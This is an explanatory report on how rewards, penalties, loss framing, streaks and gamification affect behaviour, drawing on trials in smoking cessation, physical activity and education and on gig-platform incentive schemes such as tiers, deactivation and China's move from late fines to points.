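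The researchers attribute this to dealers moving effort from the cars with the smaller potential loss to the cars with the larger one. Dealers could also steer customers from one model to another, or delay a sale that would not help meet the current target until the next month. All of this is gaming, because it protects the bonus without selling more cars. A dealer who already thinks of the bonus as its own has more reason to do it.

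### How a clawback can reduce output

Pierce and colleagues conclude more generally that loss framing gives people a stronger reason to avoid losses, which leads them to work more only if working more is how they avoid those losses.

A hypothetical car dealer makes $1,000 profit on each car and gets a $3,000 bonus for selling at least 11 in a month. The dealer can follow a steady plan that sells exactly 11 cars, or chase a large company order that may fall through. Chasing the order leads to either 16 or 10 sales with equal probability, an average of 13. If the bonus is prepaid, we assume that the dealer treats the $3,000 as already earned and that losing a dollar weighs 2.25 times as much as gaining one, as Kahneman and Tversky estimated.

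| Plan | Average sales | Felt value, bonus paid afterwards | Felt value, bonus prepaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 11 | 11,000 + 3,000 = 14,000 | 11,000 |
| Ambitious | 13 | 13,000 + half of 3,000 = 14,500 | 13,000 − half of 6,750 = 9,625 |

The dealer chooses the ambitious plan if the bonus is paid afterwards and the steady plan if the bonus is prepaid. The clawback makes the dealer more careful, and the manufacturer sells two fewer cars on average.

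This cannot happen when the plan that makes a loss less likely also makes higher output more likely at every level. Counting grids is such a task, since people can keep more of the $25 only by counting more grids or counting them better. Pierce and colleagues think this partly explains why laboratories report larger effects than workplaces, although they accept that publication bias also contributes.

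Delivery work is somewhere between the two. A courier afraid of losing a prepaid punctuality bonus can ride faster or turn down orders from slow kitchens or distant neighbourhoods. An app that measures only punctuality would record an improvement in both cases.

### People who work through a screen

Two sets of experiments have tested loss framing on people who already get their work through software. Adena, Janowska-Widomska and Harke (2026), in *Motivating Crowdworkers with Nonmonetary Incentives and Payment Framing*, recruited more than 5,500 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks such as labelling data for AI training or moderating content. They framed payment as either a gain or a potential loss, and varied whether the software praised workers with phrases such as "Great work!"

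Loss framing was somewhat more effective than gain framing, but neither the framing nor the praise had much effect on performance or motivation, though praise did make workers more satisfied with the job. These small effects on performance are consistent with the small field effects in the meta-analysis, and the sample was many times larger than in most of the earlier experiments. The quality of the work was also hard to measure, so workers could meet the formal requirement without trying harder.

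The other set consists of 12 small randomised trials on a major on-demand platform that wanted its service providers to take on more work. The researchers offered money, non-monetary incentives or both, sometimes with loss framing. Loss framing made the non-monetary incentives more effective, but not the monetary ones. When the researchers offered both, the non-monetary incentive weakened the effect of the money.

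One possible reason is that platform workers know well what an hour of their time earns, and new wording may not shift that reference point. Non-monetary incentives have no familiar value, so the platform has more freedom to define what counts as losing them. If that is right, loss framing would work better for the points and streaks in health apps than for wages.

### Schemes that people can decline

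Most of these experiments assigned people to a contract, but outside an experiment people can often refuse one. A scheme that motivates everyone who joins may still have little effect if few people join.

Whether workers avoid loss-framed pay is uncertain. Besides their own experiment, Ferraro and Tracy cite a laboratory experiment in which 80 percent of subjects chose the gain contract almost every time. In another study, factory workers were more likely to quit after receiving a penalty. But in an online experiment with 687 workers, the share who accepted a job was 11 percentage points higher when the contract was loss-framed. Ferraro and Tracy think some of these workers accepted out of curiosity about an unfamiliar contract.

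In one experiment with a T-shirt as the prize, people offered a loss contract were willing to pay $2.54 on average to take part, and people offered a gain contract $1.76. But the average can be higher for the loss contract even if most people prefer the gain contract. This would happen if eight people in ten would pay 50 cents more for the gain contract and the other two would pay $5 more for the loss contract.

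None of these workers had to put up their own money. In a deposit contract, people put up their own money and get it back only if they succeed. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared deposits with rewards among 2,538 smokers, all employees of the US pharmacy company CVS Caremark or their relatives and friends. One group received only the usual help, such as advice and, for some, free nicotine replacement.

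Smokers in the individual reward programme received $800 if saliva tests showed that they had stayed off cigarettes for six months. Those in the individual deposit programme first paid in $150, which they lost if they failed and got back with another $650 if they succeeded. Two further programmes, one with rewards and one with deposits, put smokers into groups of six, but group programmes did no better than individual ones.

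Ninety percent of the smokers offered a reward programme accepted it, compared with 13.7 percent of those offered a deposit programme. After six months, 15.7 percent of everyone offered rewards had stopped smoking, compared with 10.2 percent of everyone offered deposits and 6 percent of those who had only the usual help. But among people who accepted their programme, 52.3 percent stopped with deposits and 17.1 percent with rewards.

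These percentages work out as follows for 1,000 people offered each kind of programme. The numbers for people who declined are calculated from the others.

| | Accepted | Of these, stopped smoking | Declined | Of these, stopped smoking | Total who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 900 | 154 | 100 | 3 | 157 |
| Deposits | 137 | 72 | 863 | 30 | 102 |

The deposit programme did well with the people it reached, but the reward programme reached more than six times as many.

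This still doesn't show that deposits are three times as effective as rewards for those who accept them, because a smoker willing to bet $150 on quitting is probably more determined than average and might have quit with a reward too. A fair test would compare deposits and rewards among people who would accept either.

The trial did not observe this directly, because nobody can tell which of the 900 people who accepted rewards would also have accepted a deposit. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so about 137 of every 1,000 people offered rewards must be people who would have accepted a deposit. Halpern and colleagues assumed that anyone who would accept a deposit would also accept a reward. Their best estimate was that the odds of quitting were, to begin with, about nine times as high for deposit-takers as for people who would only accept rewards.

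After this correction, the advantage of deposits shrinks from 35 percentage points to 13.2 (confidence interval 3.1 to 22.8), which is still large. But this result depends on the estimated odds. If deposit-takers' odds were only 2.7 times as high, the advantage would be about 26 points. If they were 23 times as high, it would be about 6 points, which chance alone could explain.

Both results are true because they measure different things. An employer deciding what to offer its whole workforce should look at the totals, 15.7 percent for rewards against 10.2 for deposits. A smoker who is willing to risk $150 should look at the 13.2 points. The table also suggests that about 25 percent of smokers would have to accept deposits before they matched rewards, if new participants did as well as the existing ones. The real figure is probably higher, because the most determined smokers have already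 joined and new participants would probably do less well.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew a similar conclusion in a commentary on the trial. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that he thinks deposits are the better way to help people stop, but that rewards are "much better bets" unless someone finds a way to get people to enrol. The researchers suggested asking for a deposit of less than $150. Another option is to enrol people automatically and let the programme pay the deposit.

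Halpern, Harhay and colleagues (2018), in *A Pragmatic Trial of E-Cigarettes, Incentives, and Drugs for Smoking Cessation*, compared rewards with penalties among 6,006 smokers at 54 companies who had not opted out. One group could earn $600. Another had $600 set aside in a separate account, and the programme took money out whenever a smoker missed a milestone. In the reward group 2 percent stopped smoking for six months, compared with 2.9 percent in the account group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both rates were low because the trial included people with no interest in quitting, and only a fifth of the participants ever logged in. Among those who did, the rates were 9.5 and 12.7 percent.

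Removing the entry barrier seems to have made the deposit much less effective. The smokers had never held the $600 and may not have felt that it was theirs. Or perhaps the people who made deposits in 2015 tried so hard because they had put in their own money.

The distinction matters for apps that sell deposit contracts. *Investigating Rewards and Deposit Contract Financial Incentives for Physical Activity Behavior Change* mentions two such services, Waybetter and StickK. They appeal to employers because users pay part of the cost themselves. But everyone on such an app has chosen to risk money, so a high success rate among its users, like the 52.3 percent in the smoking trial, doesn't show what would happen if an employer or insurer offered the same contract to everyone.

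### Penalties and rewards in cooperation games

Loss framing changes how a payment looks but not its size. With real penalties and rewards, the amount differs too, since a fined courier ends up with less money than one who gets a bonus. Many studies compare penalties and rewards in games where people are tempted to let others do the work.

In a typical game, four players each have some tokens and can put them into a shared pot. Every token in the pot gives each player 0.4 tokens, so the group receives 1.6 in total. The player who put it in gets back only 0.4, and so is 0.6 worse off. The group earns the most if everyone contributes all their tokens, but each player earns more by keeping their own. A reward of more than 0.6 for each token contributed makes contributing the better choice for each player, and so does a fine of more than 0.6 for each token kept.

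*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, collected 187 measurements of the effect of adding rewards or punishments to cooperation games. Rewards raised cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations and punishments by 0.70. The two effects were statistically equivalent, so the analysis doesn't show that punishment works better. It included 37 unpublished results, which makes publication bias less of a worry than in the loss-framing literature.

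Rewards and punishments both worked better when they cost the giver something. Balliet and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people respond to the motives they see behind an incentive. A player who pays to punish a freeloader evidently cares about the group, but one who punishes for free may not. Punishment also worked better when the same players stayed together for several rounds. It made no difference whether the incentives came from other players or from a central authority.

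If the same reasoning applies to software, automated penalties have a weakness, because an app can deduct points without expense or sacrifice. But couriers and platforms don't share a pot as the players in these games did, and none of the players depended on the outcome for a living.

The effects in the games are also far larger than those of incentives at work or school. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies of how payment affects performance, including school grades, blood donations and work output. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect in field experiments was zero or tiny, whatever the size or framing of the reward. In laboratories the average partial correlation was 0.07, which means that payment accounted for about half of one percent of the differences in performance.

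A player in the games controls the outcome completely by deciding how many tokens to give, but a student's grade or a dealer's sales also depend on ability, luck and other people. Averaging over such different activities can also hide strong effects in some of them. In the 2015 smoking trial, for example, rewards raised the share of people who quit from 6 to 15.7 percent.

But loss framing adds little where money has little effect. Suppose a bonus raises output by half a percent, and people respond 2.25 times as strongly when they stand to lose the same sum, which is about the most loss aversion could be expected to add. Output would then rise by a little over one percent. A platform might still want the extra half a percent, since new wording costs it almost nothing. A prepaid bonus, however, ties up money for a month and, as with the car dealers, gives people more reason to protect the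 bonus at the expense of the work.

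## What do points, badges and streaks do, and what remains when they stop?

Gamification is the use of points, badges, levels, streaks and rankings outside games.

### Points, badges and rankings

An exercise app that gives a point for each walk, or a badge for the tenth, offers a reward. People who ignore the points are no worse off than before, unless something else depends on them, such as the orders a courier receives. Points and badges also show people how much they have done, which may be the only reason some users value them.

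A ranking rewards only a few people. If an app displays its ten most active users out of a thousand, anyone who enters the list pushes someone else off it. Walking another kilometre will not get the user in 600th place onto the list, but the user in tenth place may drop off it after resting for a day. Some apps rank users within small groups so that more of them are close to a promotion or demotion.

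Levels and badges usually have a threshold, and people tend to try harder as they approach it. Psychologists call this the goal gradient. Clark Hull described it in the 1930s in rats, which ran faster as they got closer to food. In 2006 the marketing researchers Ran Kivetz, Oleg Urminsky and Yuhuang Zheng found that customers at a university café, who got a free coffee after ten purchases, came back sooner the closer they were to the free one. Customers whose card had twelve spaces, two of them already stamped, filled it faster than customers with an ordinary ten-space card, though both groups had to buy ten coffees. After the free coffee, customers slowed down again.

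### How a streak becomes a penalty

A streak counts how many times in a row someone has done something. On the first day, the user can only gain. By day 100, one missed day resets the count to zero, and rebuilding it takes another 100 days. The streak began as a reward but now works as a penalty, because the user's baseline has moved from no streak to a long one. Once the streak breaks, the threat of losing it is gone, and the user no longer has that reason to continue.

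*On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) reports seven experiments on how intact and broken streaks affect people's choices. In one, which INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating* describes, participants did three strength exercises, logged them in an app, then did a fourth. The researchers told some of them that the app had not logged the fourth. For their next exercise, 66 percent of those with an intact streak chose strength again, compared with 58 percent of those with a broken one. Both groups knew they had done the same four exercises, so the difference came from the log alone.

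The effect was stronger when people blamed themselves for breaking the streak than when they blamed something else, such as a fault in the app. It was weaker when they could repair the streak. Nearly half of the participants were willing to do something unpleasant, such as watching an advertisement, to save or restore a streak. An app can therefore create a loss and then charge users to avoid it. The language-learning app Duolingo, for example, sells a "streak freeze" that protects the streak if the user misses a day, and users buy it with in-app currency.

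Most of these experiments simulated an app and measured what people did in the minutes that followed. *Streaks to Success* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with 60,000 pupils in Peru who had used a maths app during the school year. For six weeks of the summer holidays, some families received a weekly reminder that new exercises were available. Others received the reminder and a second message that either drew attention to the child's streak of completed weeks or gave personal encouragement without mentioning streaks. A control group received no messages.

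| Group | Used the app at least once | Of these, average share of weeks used | Share of all pupil-weeks with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5.3% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Personal encouragement | 9.1% | 38.6% | 3.5% |
| Streak messages | 8.1% | 41.1% | 3.3% |

The last column multiplies the other two. Personal encouragement brought in more pupils, but streak messages were better at keeping them, so their combined results were about equal. With either type of message, more than nine in ten pupils never opened the app. Pupils who got streak messages scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher on a final test than the control group, but only about 1,500 pupils took the test, and the advantage of streak messages over the other messages was not statistically significant.

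The Peruvian trial found no sign that streak messages discouraged pupils. Khan Academy, an education website, had dropped its streaks because it worried that losing one for reasons outside learners' control would discourage them. The trial's result doesn't rule out this concern, because in Peru a streak counted weeks instead of days, and pupils who broke one received a message promoting the benefits of starting again. Duolingo, which has kept its streaks, reported that highlighting them raised the number of daily users by 1 percent and the share of users still active after two weeks by 3 percent.

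Streaks can also determine pay. Suppose a worker earns 1 yuan for the first task, 2 for the second and 3 for every further task done without a break. A break after the tenth task lowers the next two payments to 1 and 2 yuan, which costs the worker 3 yuan. At a flat rate of 3 yuan per task, the worker would earn more in total and lose only time by taking a break.

*The Motivating Power of Streaks* reports six experiments in which 4,493 people did more work for streak rewards than for larger, stable payments. The requirement to do the tasks consecutively explained the result, not the rising pay. The experiments included a simulated food-delivery job, and participants took fewer breaks, according to Harvard Business Review's *To Motivate Workers, Reward Them for "Streaks"* (2025). Real delivery riders may earn bonuses for working several days in a row, and taking fewer breaks may not be an improvement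 for someone riding in traffic.

### A year of walking for points or money

The BE ACTIVE trial is one of the longest tests comparing points with money. Fanaroff, Patel and colleagues report it in *Effect of Gamification, Financial Incentives, or Both to Increase Physical Activity*. They recruited 1,062 patients in Philadelphia, with a median age of 67, who had heart disease or a high risk of it. Each wore a step counter and chose a daily goal, usually 33 to 50 percent above their baseline, which averaged about 5,000 steps. Everyone got a daily text message saying whether they had met the previous day's goal.

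A control group received nothing else. A second group received $14 in a virtual account every week and lost $2 for each day they missed their goal. A third group played a game with the same structure, starting each week with 70 points and losing 10 for each missed day. The fourth group had both the money and the game.

Ryu and colleagues (2025) describe the rest of the game's rules in *What motivates participants*. The game had five levels, from blue to platinum. Players who finished the week with at least 40 points went up a level, and the others went down. Every eight weeks, players in the two lowest levels returned to the middle one, which gave them something to lose again. A friend or relative received a weekly report, and anyone at platinum level when the game ended won a trophy.

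The $2 is at stake every day, but the points can settle a player's level before the week ends. Meeting the goal on four days a week is enough to go up a level, so the seventh day decides the level only for a player who met it on exactly three of the first six. For someone who meets the goal on a random half of all days, that happens in only 31 percent of weeks.

By the definitions used here, both schemes are rewards with loss framing, since nobody had the points or the money before the trial. No group was offered the $14 as an ordinary bonus, so the trial can't show whether the loss framing helped.

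The table shows the increase in people's daily steps from baseline, using figures from PACE-CME's *Gamification and financial incentives increase physical activity in patients at risk* (2024). The incentives ran for twelve months, and the researchers then followed everyone for another six. The lead over the control group is the researchers' adjusted estimate, which differs slightly from the result of subtracting the control group's increase.

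| Group | Gain during the 12 months | Lead over control | Gain in the 6 months after | Lead over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,418 | | 1,245 | |
| Game | 1,954 | 538 | 1,708 | 460 |
| Money | 1,915 | 492 | 1,576 | 328 |
| Both | 2,297 | 868 | 1,831 | 576 |

The control group gained nearly three quarters as much as the people who played the game. Setting a goal and hearing about it every day probably explains much of that gain. But the trial admitted only people who had averaged fewer than 7,500 steps over a single week, and some of them may just have had an unusually inactive week and then gone back to normal.

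In the six months after the incentives ended, the game group kept about 85 percent of its lead, and the groups that had received money kept about two thirds. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect of points lasts longer than that of money. The American College of Cardiology's *BE ACTIVE* (2024) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 82 to 838 steps for the game's lead in that period and −50 to 706 for the money's. Only the group with both incentives kept a statistically significant lead. Because the researchers made three comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.017, and the game's was 0.0171.

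The six months also don't show what happens when the software goes away, because the daily texts continued. By the last month, the researchers had step counts for only about 70 percent of days and estimated the rest. If people who had stopped walking also stopped wearing the device, the gains are overstated.

Fanaroff (2024), in *Rigorous Testing of Behavior Change Interventions*, puts the cost of the game at about $450 per person, including the step counter, and says the money added about $400 without any additional benefit. But the money may have helped, because people given both the game and the money gained 343 more steps a day than people given the game alone. The trial was too small to tell reliably whether a difference of that size was real. Fewer than 2 percent of the patients the researchers contacted entered the trial, although some were ineligible because they already walked enough.

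Ryu and colleagues interviewed 55 participants, 30 of whom had increased their steps a lot and 25 only a little. Many said that $2 a day was too little to motivate them. "It was more that somebody was watching me," said one participant who had received the money. Some of the less successful players had not realised they were in a game. The researchers did not interview the control group, whose results are the best evidence that being watched matters.

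Similar games have had mixed results elsewhere. *Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity* tested one on overweight US veterans for twelve weeks. The game raised their step counts only when combined with money, and the gain faded after the incentives stopped. *Effect of Behaviorally Designed Gamification With Social Incentives on Lifestyle Modification* tested three versions on diabetes patients for a year. The competitive version added 606 steps a day relative to the control group, and the version with a supportive friend or relative added 503. The collaborative version added 280, which could be due to chance. In a small trial, *A pilot randomized clinical trial of gamification to increase medication adherence* gave patients 90 points a week and took away 10 for each day they missed their medication or blood-pressure report. It found no effect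 on whether they took their medicine, though the control group also received daily reminders.

### Crowding out

People who are rewarded for an activity they enjoy may come to see it as something they do for the reward. When the reward stops, they may then do less of the activity than they did before the reward started. This weakening of a person's own motivation is called crowding out. In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci paid students to solve puzzles and found that, once the pay stopped, they spent less of their free time on the puzzles than students he had never paid.

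*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. The table gives the results in standard deviations. "Free choice" is what people did once the task was optional and unrewarded.

| Incentive | Effect on free choice | Effect on stated interest |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Reward for finishing | −0.36 | −0.17 |
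| Reward for doing well | −0.28 | No clear effect |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

An effect of −0.40 lowers an average person by about 16 places among 100 people who received no reward. In the same meta-analysis, tangible rewards tended to harm children more than college students, and praise helped children less.

Other psychologists disputed these results. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded in a 1994 meta-analysis that the harm was limited and easy to prevent. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), Deci, Koestner and Ryan called that analysis seriously flawed. Cameron, Banko and Pierce responded with a new meta-analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*.

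Much of the dispute is about boring tasks. Deci and colleagues objected to averaging them with interesting ones, because people have no interest in them to lose. Cameron and colleagues replied that rewards make people more willing to do boring tasks, which is what schools and employers often use them for. On interesting tasks, they found harm only when people expected a tangible reward that depended little on how well they did. Unlike Deci and colleagues, they found that rewards for good performance did no harm. Both sides agree that praise helps, and that promising people a prize just for taking part in something they already enjoy tends to reduce their interest in it.

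BE ACTIVE shows no crowding out. The group that received money stayed ahead of the control group after the payments stopped, when it should have fallen behind if the money had destroyed people's own reasons to walk. *The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees*, a systematic review, describes a similar result from a scheme that paid $10 per gym visit for eight weeks. After it ended, gym use remained higher than in the control group, by 3.6 percentage points among people who had not been gym members and by 9.3 among members. The review's other evidence on what lasts is inconsistent. Many of the people in these programmes had little enthusiasm for exercise to begin with, and a running app that pays keen runners may do more damage to their motivation.

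Points and badges are somewhere between money and praise. An unannounced badge is close to praise, while one that people know they can earn by logging in is more like a reward for taking part. The economist Jana Gallus tested unannounced, purely symbolic awards on about 4,000 new editors of the German-language Wikipedia. Those who received one were about 20 percent more likely to be active the following month, and some effect lasted for a year. *Power and Pitfalls of Gamification* uses this result as its example of gamification that works.

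### A fine that raised lateness

Research on crowding out mostly concerns rewards, but its most famous example involves a penalty. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents picked up their children late. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at these centres rose for several weeks and settled at almost twice its earlier level. The other four centres saw no such change.

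Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt that they were imposing on the teacher until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy, weakening a moral motive. Or they may not have known how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. In that case the fine replaced a vague threat with a mild one, and the parents' motives need not have changed.

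When the centres abolished the fine after twelve weeks, lateness stayed at the higher level. The study followed parents for only four more weeks, so it doesn't show whether the change was permanent. The data were weekly totals for each centre, so they don't show whether many parents became a little less punctual or a few came late all the time. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) collected more detailed data for that reason in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*.

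Fines don't always backfire in this way. In a French city that fined late parents, lateness fell. The city had involved parents in designing the rule, justified it by the trouble lateness caused the staff, and based the fine on the length of the delay and the family's income. As a last resort, it could exclude the child. These features made it hard to see the fine as simply the price of being late.

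For software, the Haifa study is mainly a warning about small automatic penalties. A platform can charge 10 yuan for lateness without anyone confronting the courier, and the courier can decide that delivering late is worth the 10 yuan. The study also suggests that abolishing the fine may not bring back the old behaviour. It gives no reason to think that a large penalty fails to deter people, or that a small reward would have worked better.

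### More activity, but not always more learning

Gamification is especially common in education. *Gamification Box* (2026) reviews studies in which points, levels and scoreboards reliably made learners more engaged but had mixed effects on performance. One reason for the difference may be how researchers measure success. *From Early Participation to Later Completion* (2026) points out that the activities that earn points may overlap with the outcome used to judge the scheme. If an app gives points for opening lessons and researchers then count opened lessons, the scheme will look successful whether or not anyone learned more.

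Meta-analyses report positive average effects, some very large. *Demographic Trends in Digital Lifelong Learning in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis of nursing education with an effect of 0.99 standard deviations on achievement, enough to move an average student past 34 of every 100 classmates. But the confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 1.44, and the analysis combines points and badges with complete educational games, which teach the material themselves. A 2020 meta-analysis of gamification alone, by Michael Sailer and Lisa Homner, also found benefits for learning, motivation and behaviour, but the results for motivation and behaviour were less stable when they looked only at the more rigorous studies. A 2023 review found that engagement rose in the short term but that motivation might decline as learners got used to the game.

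### Games that the boss chooses

Someone who downloads a language app has chosen to play, but an employee whose manager introduces a sales game may not have. In *Mandatory Fun*, Mollick and Rothbard tested such a game at a fast-growing technology company. It involved over 200 salespeople in three groups, according to ICOS (2012), a seminar series at the University of Michigan. Mollick and Rothbard counted employees as consenting if they accepted the game as something they were willing to take part in, which is more than not objecting to it. The game improved how consenting employees felt at work but made the others feel worse.

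Performance changed less. Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton that it dropped slightly among people who did not consent, with no matching improvement among those who did. A manager who introduces a game to raise sales therefore has little to gain and could lose some goodwill.

The experiment randomly assigned the game but not consent to it. Salespeople who welcomed the game may already have been more cheerful or fonder of competition, so the results don't prove that obtaining consent would have made the others happier. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, Mollick and Rothbard found that people were more likely to consent when the game seemed legitimate and they felt they had some control. An employer can influence both, for example by letting staff help choose the game or turn it off.

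## How do work platforms reward and punish?

Couriers and drivers who work through a platform seldom deal with a human supervisor. Software offers them jobs, times them, collects customers' ratings, works out their pay and sometimes closes their accounts. This practice, called algorithmic management, uses both rewards and penalties and often calculates them from the same score.

### Surge pay, target bonuses and tiers

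Surge pay is the simplest reward. When customers in an area want more rides or meals than the workers there can handle, the app pays more per job to anyone who logs on or drives over, regardless of past performance.

A target bonus is a lump sum for completing a set number of trips or hours. Ilagan (2024) interviewed delivery riders and drivers in the Philippines for *When apps are gamified, workers rarely win*. One rider in Metro Manila had made 22 deliveries the day before. She earned 1,372 pesos in fees, or about 62 pesos per delivery, and a 200-peso bonus for reaching a trip target. If her last delivery reached the target, it earned her about 262 pesos, more than four times the average fee. A rider who is tired after 21 deliveries then has a strong reason to make one more.

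Her total was far above the local minimum wage of 610 pesos a day, but she still had to pay for fuel, food and repairs. Riders who earned more than the minimum wage complained to Ilagan that it took them 12 to 15 hours a day.

Platforms sort workers into tiers by recent activity, ratings or punctuality, and give higher tiers larger bonuses, better jobs or lower charges. Badges work the same way when they come with benefits. The Chinese city of Suzhou added such benefits to a points scheme for riders in July 2026, according to 千龙网's *骑手等红灯不扣时，柔性治理破解算法困局* (2026). Riders gain points for obeying traffic law and volunteering and lose them for violations. They can exchange points for cash, medical check-ups, or preferential treatment in housing and residence registration.

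### When a tier becomes a penalty

Suppose 100 riders share 1,000 orders a day at 10 yuan each, so that everyone earns 100 yuan. The platform then puts the better-performing half in a top tier and offers them orders first. They now get 12 orders a day and earn 120 yuan, while the others get 8 and earn 80. The platform still pays out 10,000 yuan in total, so the top tier's extra earnings come entirely from the other riders. A rider who falls out of the top tier loses 40 yuan a day, twice the 20 yuan gained when the tier was created.

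The platform could instead pay top-tier riders an extra 20 yuan a day from its own funds. Nobody would then earn less than 100 yuan, and everyone in the tier would be rewarded. But a rider who has earned 120 yuan a day for a year will probably see a demotion as a fine.

Global Voices reports that Keeta, the Hong Kong delivery app, lowered its baseline pay before launching K Go, its priority scheme. The average rate fell from 60 to 50 Hong Kong dollars for longer trips, and from 50 to between 30 and 40 for shorter ones. Riders who joined K Go gave up a further 20 to 30 percent, so a shorter trip that once paid 50 dollars and was cut to 35 would pay them between 24.50 and 28.

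In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that a similar ranking system unlawfully penalised Deliveroo's Italian riders (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Riders who missed work got less access to shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike.

### Ratings and deactivation

A worker can lose jobs because of a customer's rating, and can lose their account after a string of low ratings. This affects what workers are willing to refuse. Simet and Bacciarelli cite Human Rights Watch research across a dozen countries in which drivers accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings.

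Deactivation, the suspension or closing of an account, is the heaviest penalty a platform has, and it can affect people who have done nothing wrong. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third had lost access to an account through an algorithm's decision. Nearly half of those, or about 15% of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the true share could be lower, though even a much lower share would be serious for workers with no other income.

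In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost 825 million euros over automated deactivations. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily closed drivers' accounts if it suspected fraud or their ratings were too low, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority found that no human had taken these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Its deputy chair said that "drivers were deactivated without warning", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine.

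### Four bonuses in thirty Thai regions

Platforms constantly test bonuses, but outsiders rarely see the results. Sinchaisri's *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers* describes one exception, a field experiment in July and August 2025 that compared four kinds of bonus on a large Thai food-delivery platform in 30 regions outside Bangkok.

| What counts | Each day on its own | Several days together |
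|---|---|---|
| Hours online | Bonus for enough hours that day, including enough at peak times | Weekly bonus for enough such days, sometimes including fixed busy days |
| Completed orders | Bonus for enough orders that day | Bonus for enough orders on every day of a part of the week |

The platform sorted riders into three tiers by recent activity and performance, and set higher targets for the more active ones. It gave the same scheme to a whole region for a week at a time, because riders in a town compete for the same orders. If it had offered a bonus to only half of them, those riders would have taken orders from the rest, and the comparison would have exaggerated the bonus's effect.

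Each month began with a week without regional bonuses. For the next two weeks, every region had one of the four schemes or none. In each of those weeks, each scheme ran in six regions, spread evenly across strong, contested and weak markets.

Hour-based guarantees generally cost less than order-based bonuses per extra hour that riders spent online, although the ranking varied between markets and tiers. The comparison counts only extra hours because many riders earn bonuses for work they would have done anyway. Suppose 60 riders each earn a 50-baht bonus for spending eight hours online. If 40 would have worked eight hours without it and the other 20 each added three hours, the platform spent 3,000 baht on 60 extra hours, or 50 baht per extra hour.

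This way of measuring costs favours hour-based schemes because it counts the hours they pay for. An order bonus also gives riders a reason to accept deliveries they would otherwise turn down, which can be very useful to a platform that has enough riders online but too many refusals. With a bonus for hours alone, riders can decline long trips and still qualify.

The same bonus also had different effects depending on which bonus the region had the week before. Sinchaisri's model contains two mechanisms that could produce this. One is routine, meaning that a rider who went out on six days last week because of a bonus finds it easier to go out again this week.

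The other is the reference point. Suppose riders normally earn 400 baht a day. One week a generous bonus raises this to 550 for some of them, and the next week a smaller bonus brings everyone to 500. Riders who missed the generous bonus see a gain of 100 baht, while those who had it see a shortfall of 50. If each baht of shortfall hurts as much as losing another baht, the day feels worth only 450 to the second group. Only the first group goes to work if no rider will work for a day that feels worth less than 470 baht.

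The two mechanisms work in opposite directions, so a bonus that gets people working may make the next one either more or less effective. The abstract reports that history mattered, but it gives no effect sizes and doesn't attribute the result to either mechanism. The evidence for any particular order is also limited, because each of the 20 possible sequences of two different conditions occurs in only three regions in the published schedule. No region has the same scheme two weeks in a row, so the experiment can't show how a bonus performs once riders have got used to it.

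### How Chinese delivery apps gave up late fines

The best-documented change from penalties to points was in China, where delivery apps used to deduct money from riders' pay for late orders. The industry white paper's figure of 7 to 15 percent of monthly income would mean 700 to 1,500 yuan for a rider earning 10,000 a month. However, *Riders Gain Power to Block Abusive Customers as China's Delivery Reforms Grow* (Zheng, 2025) describes the figure ambiguously as "monthly income losses".

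The fine for one late order could cancel out a courier's pay for ten punctual ones. In *为平台取消超时罚款叫好*, a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai, 秦 (2026) notes that couriers earned a few yuan at most per delivery, while fines were often tens of yuan or even a hundred.

Meituan, the largest of the platforms, has two main groups of riders. Dedicated riders work in teams on fixed schedules, and crowdsourced riders log on when they like. According to 赵, the company began dropping fines for dedicated riders in 2022. In December 2024 it started a trial in Quanzhou, Fujian province, in which crowdsourced riders lost points for late orders and earned points for punctual ones. Early in 2025 it began testing the Anzhun card, the points system modelled on a driving licence. In late August it promised to end fines for lateness everywhere by the end of the year.

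Its competitors followed within weeks. In September 2025 Ele.me, now Taobao Flash Shopping, signed an agreement with riders' representatives to phase out the fines. *Food delivery platforms to do away with financial penalties, sparking debate* (Guo and Wang, 2025) reports that it tested a points system in cities including Nantong and Changzhou. In October JD began a trial in 25 cities, in which the number of points a rider lost depended on how late the order was, according to Sixth Tone.

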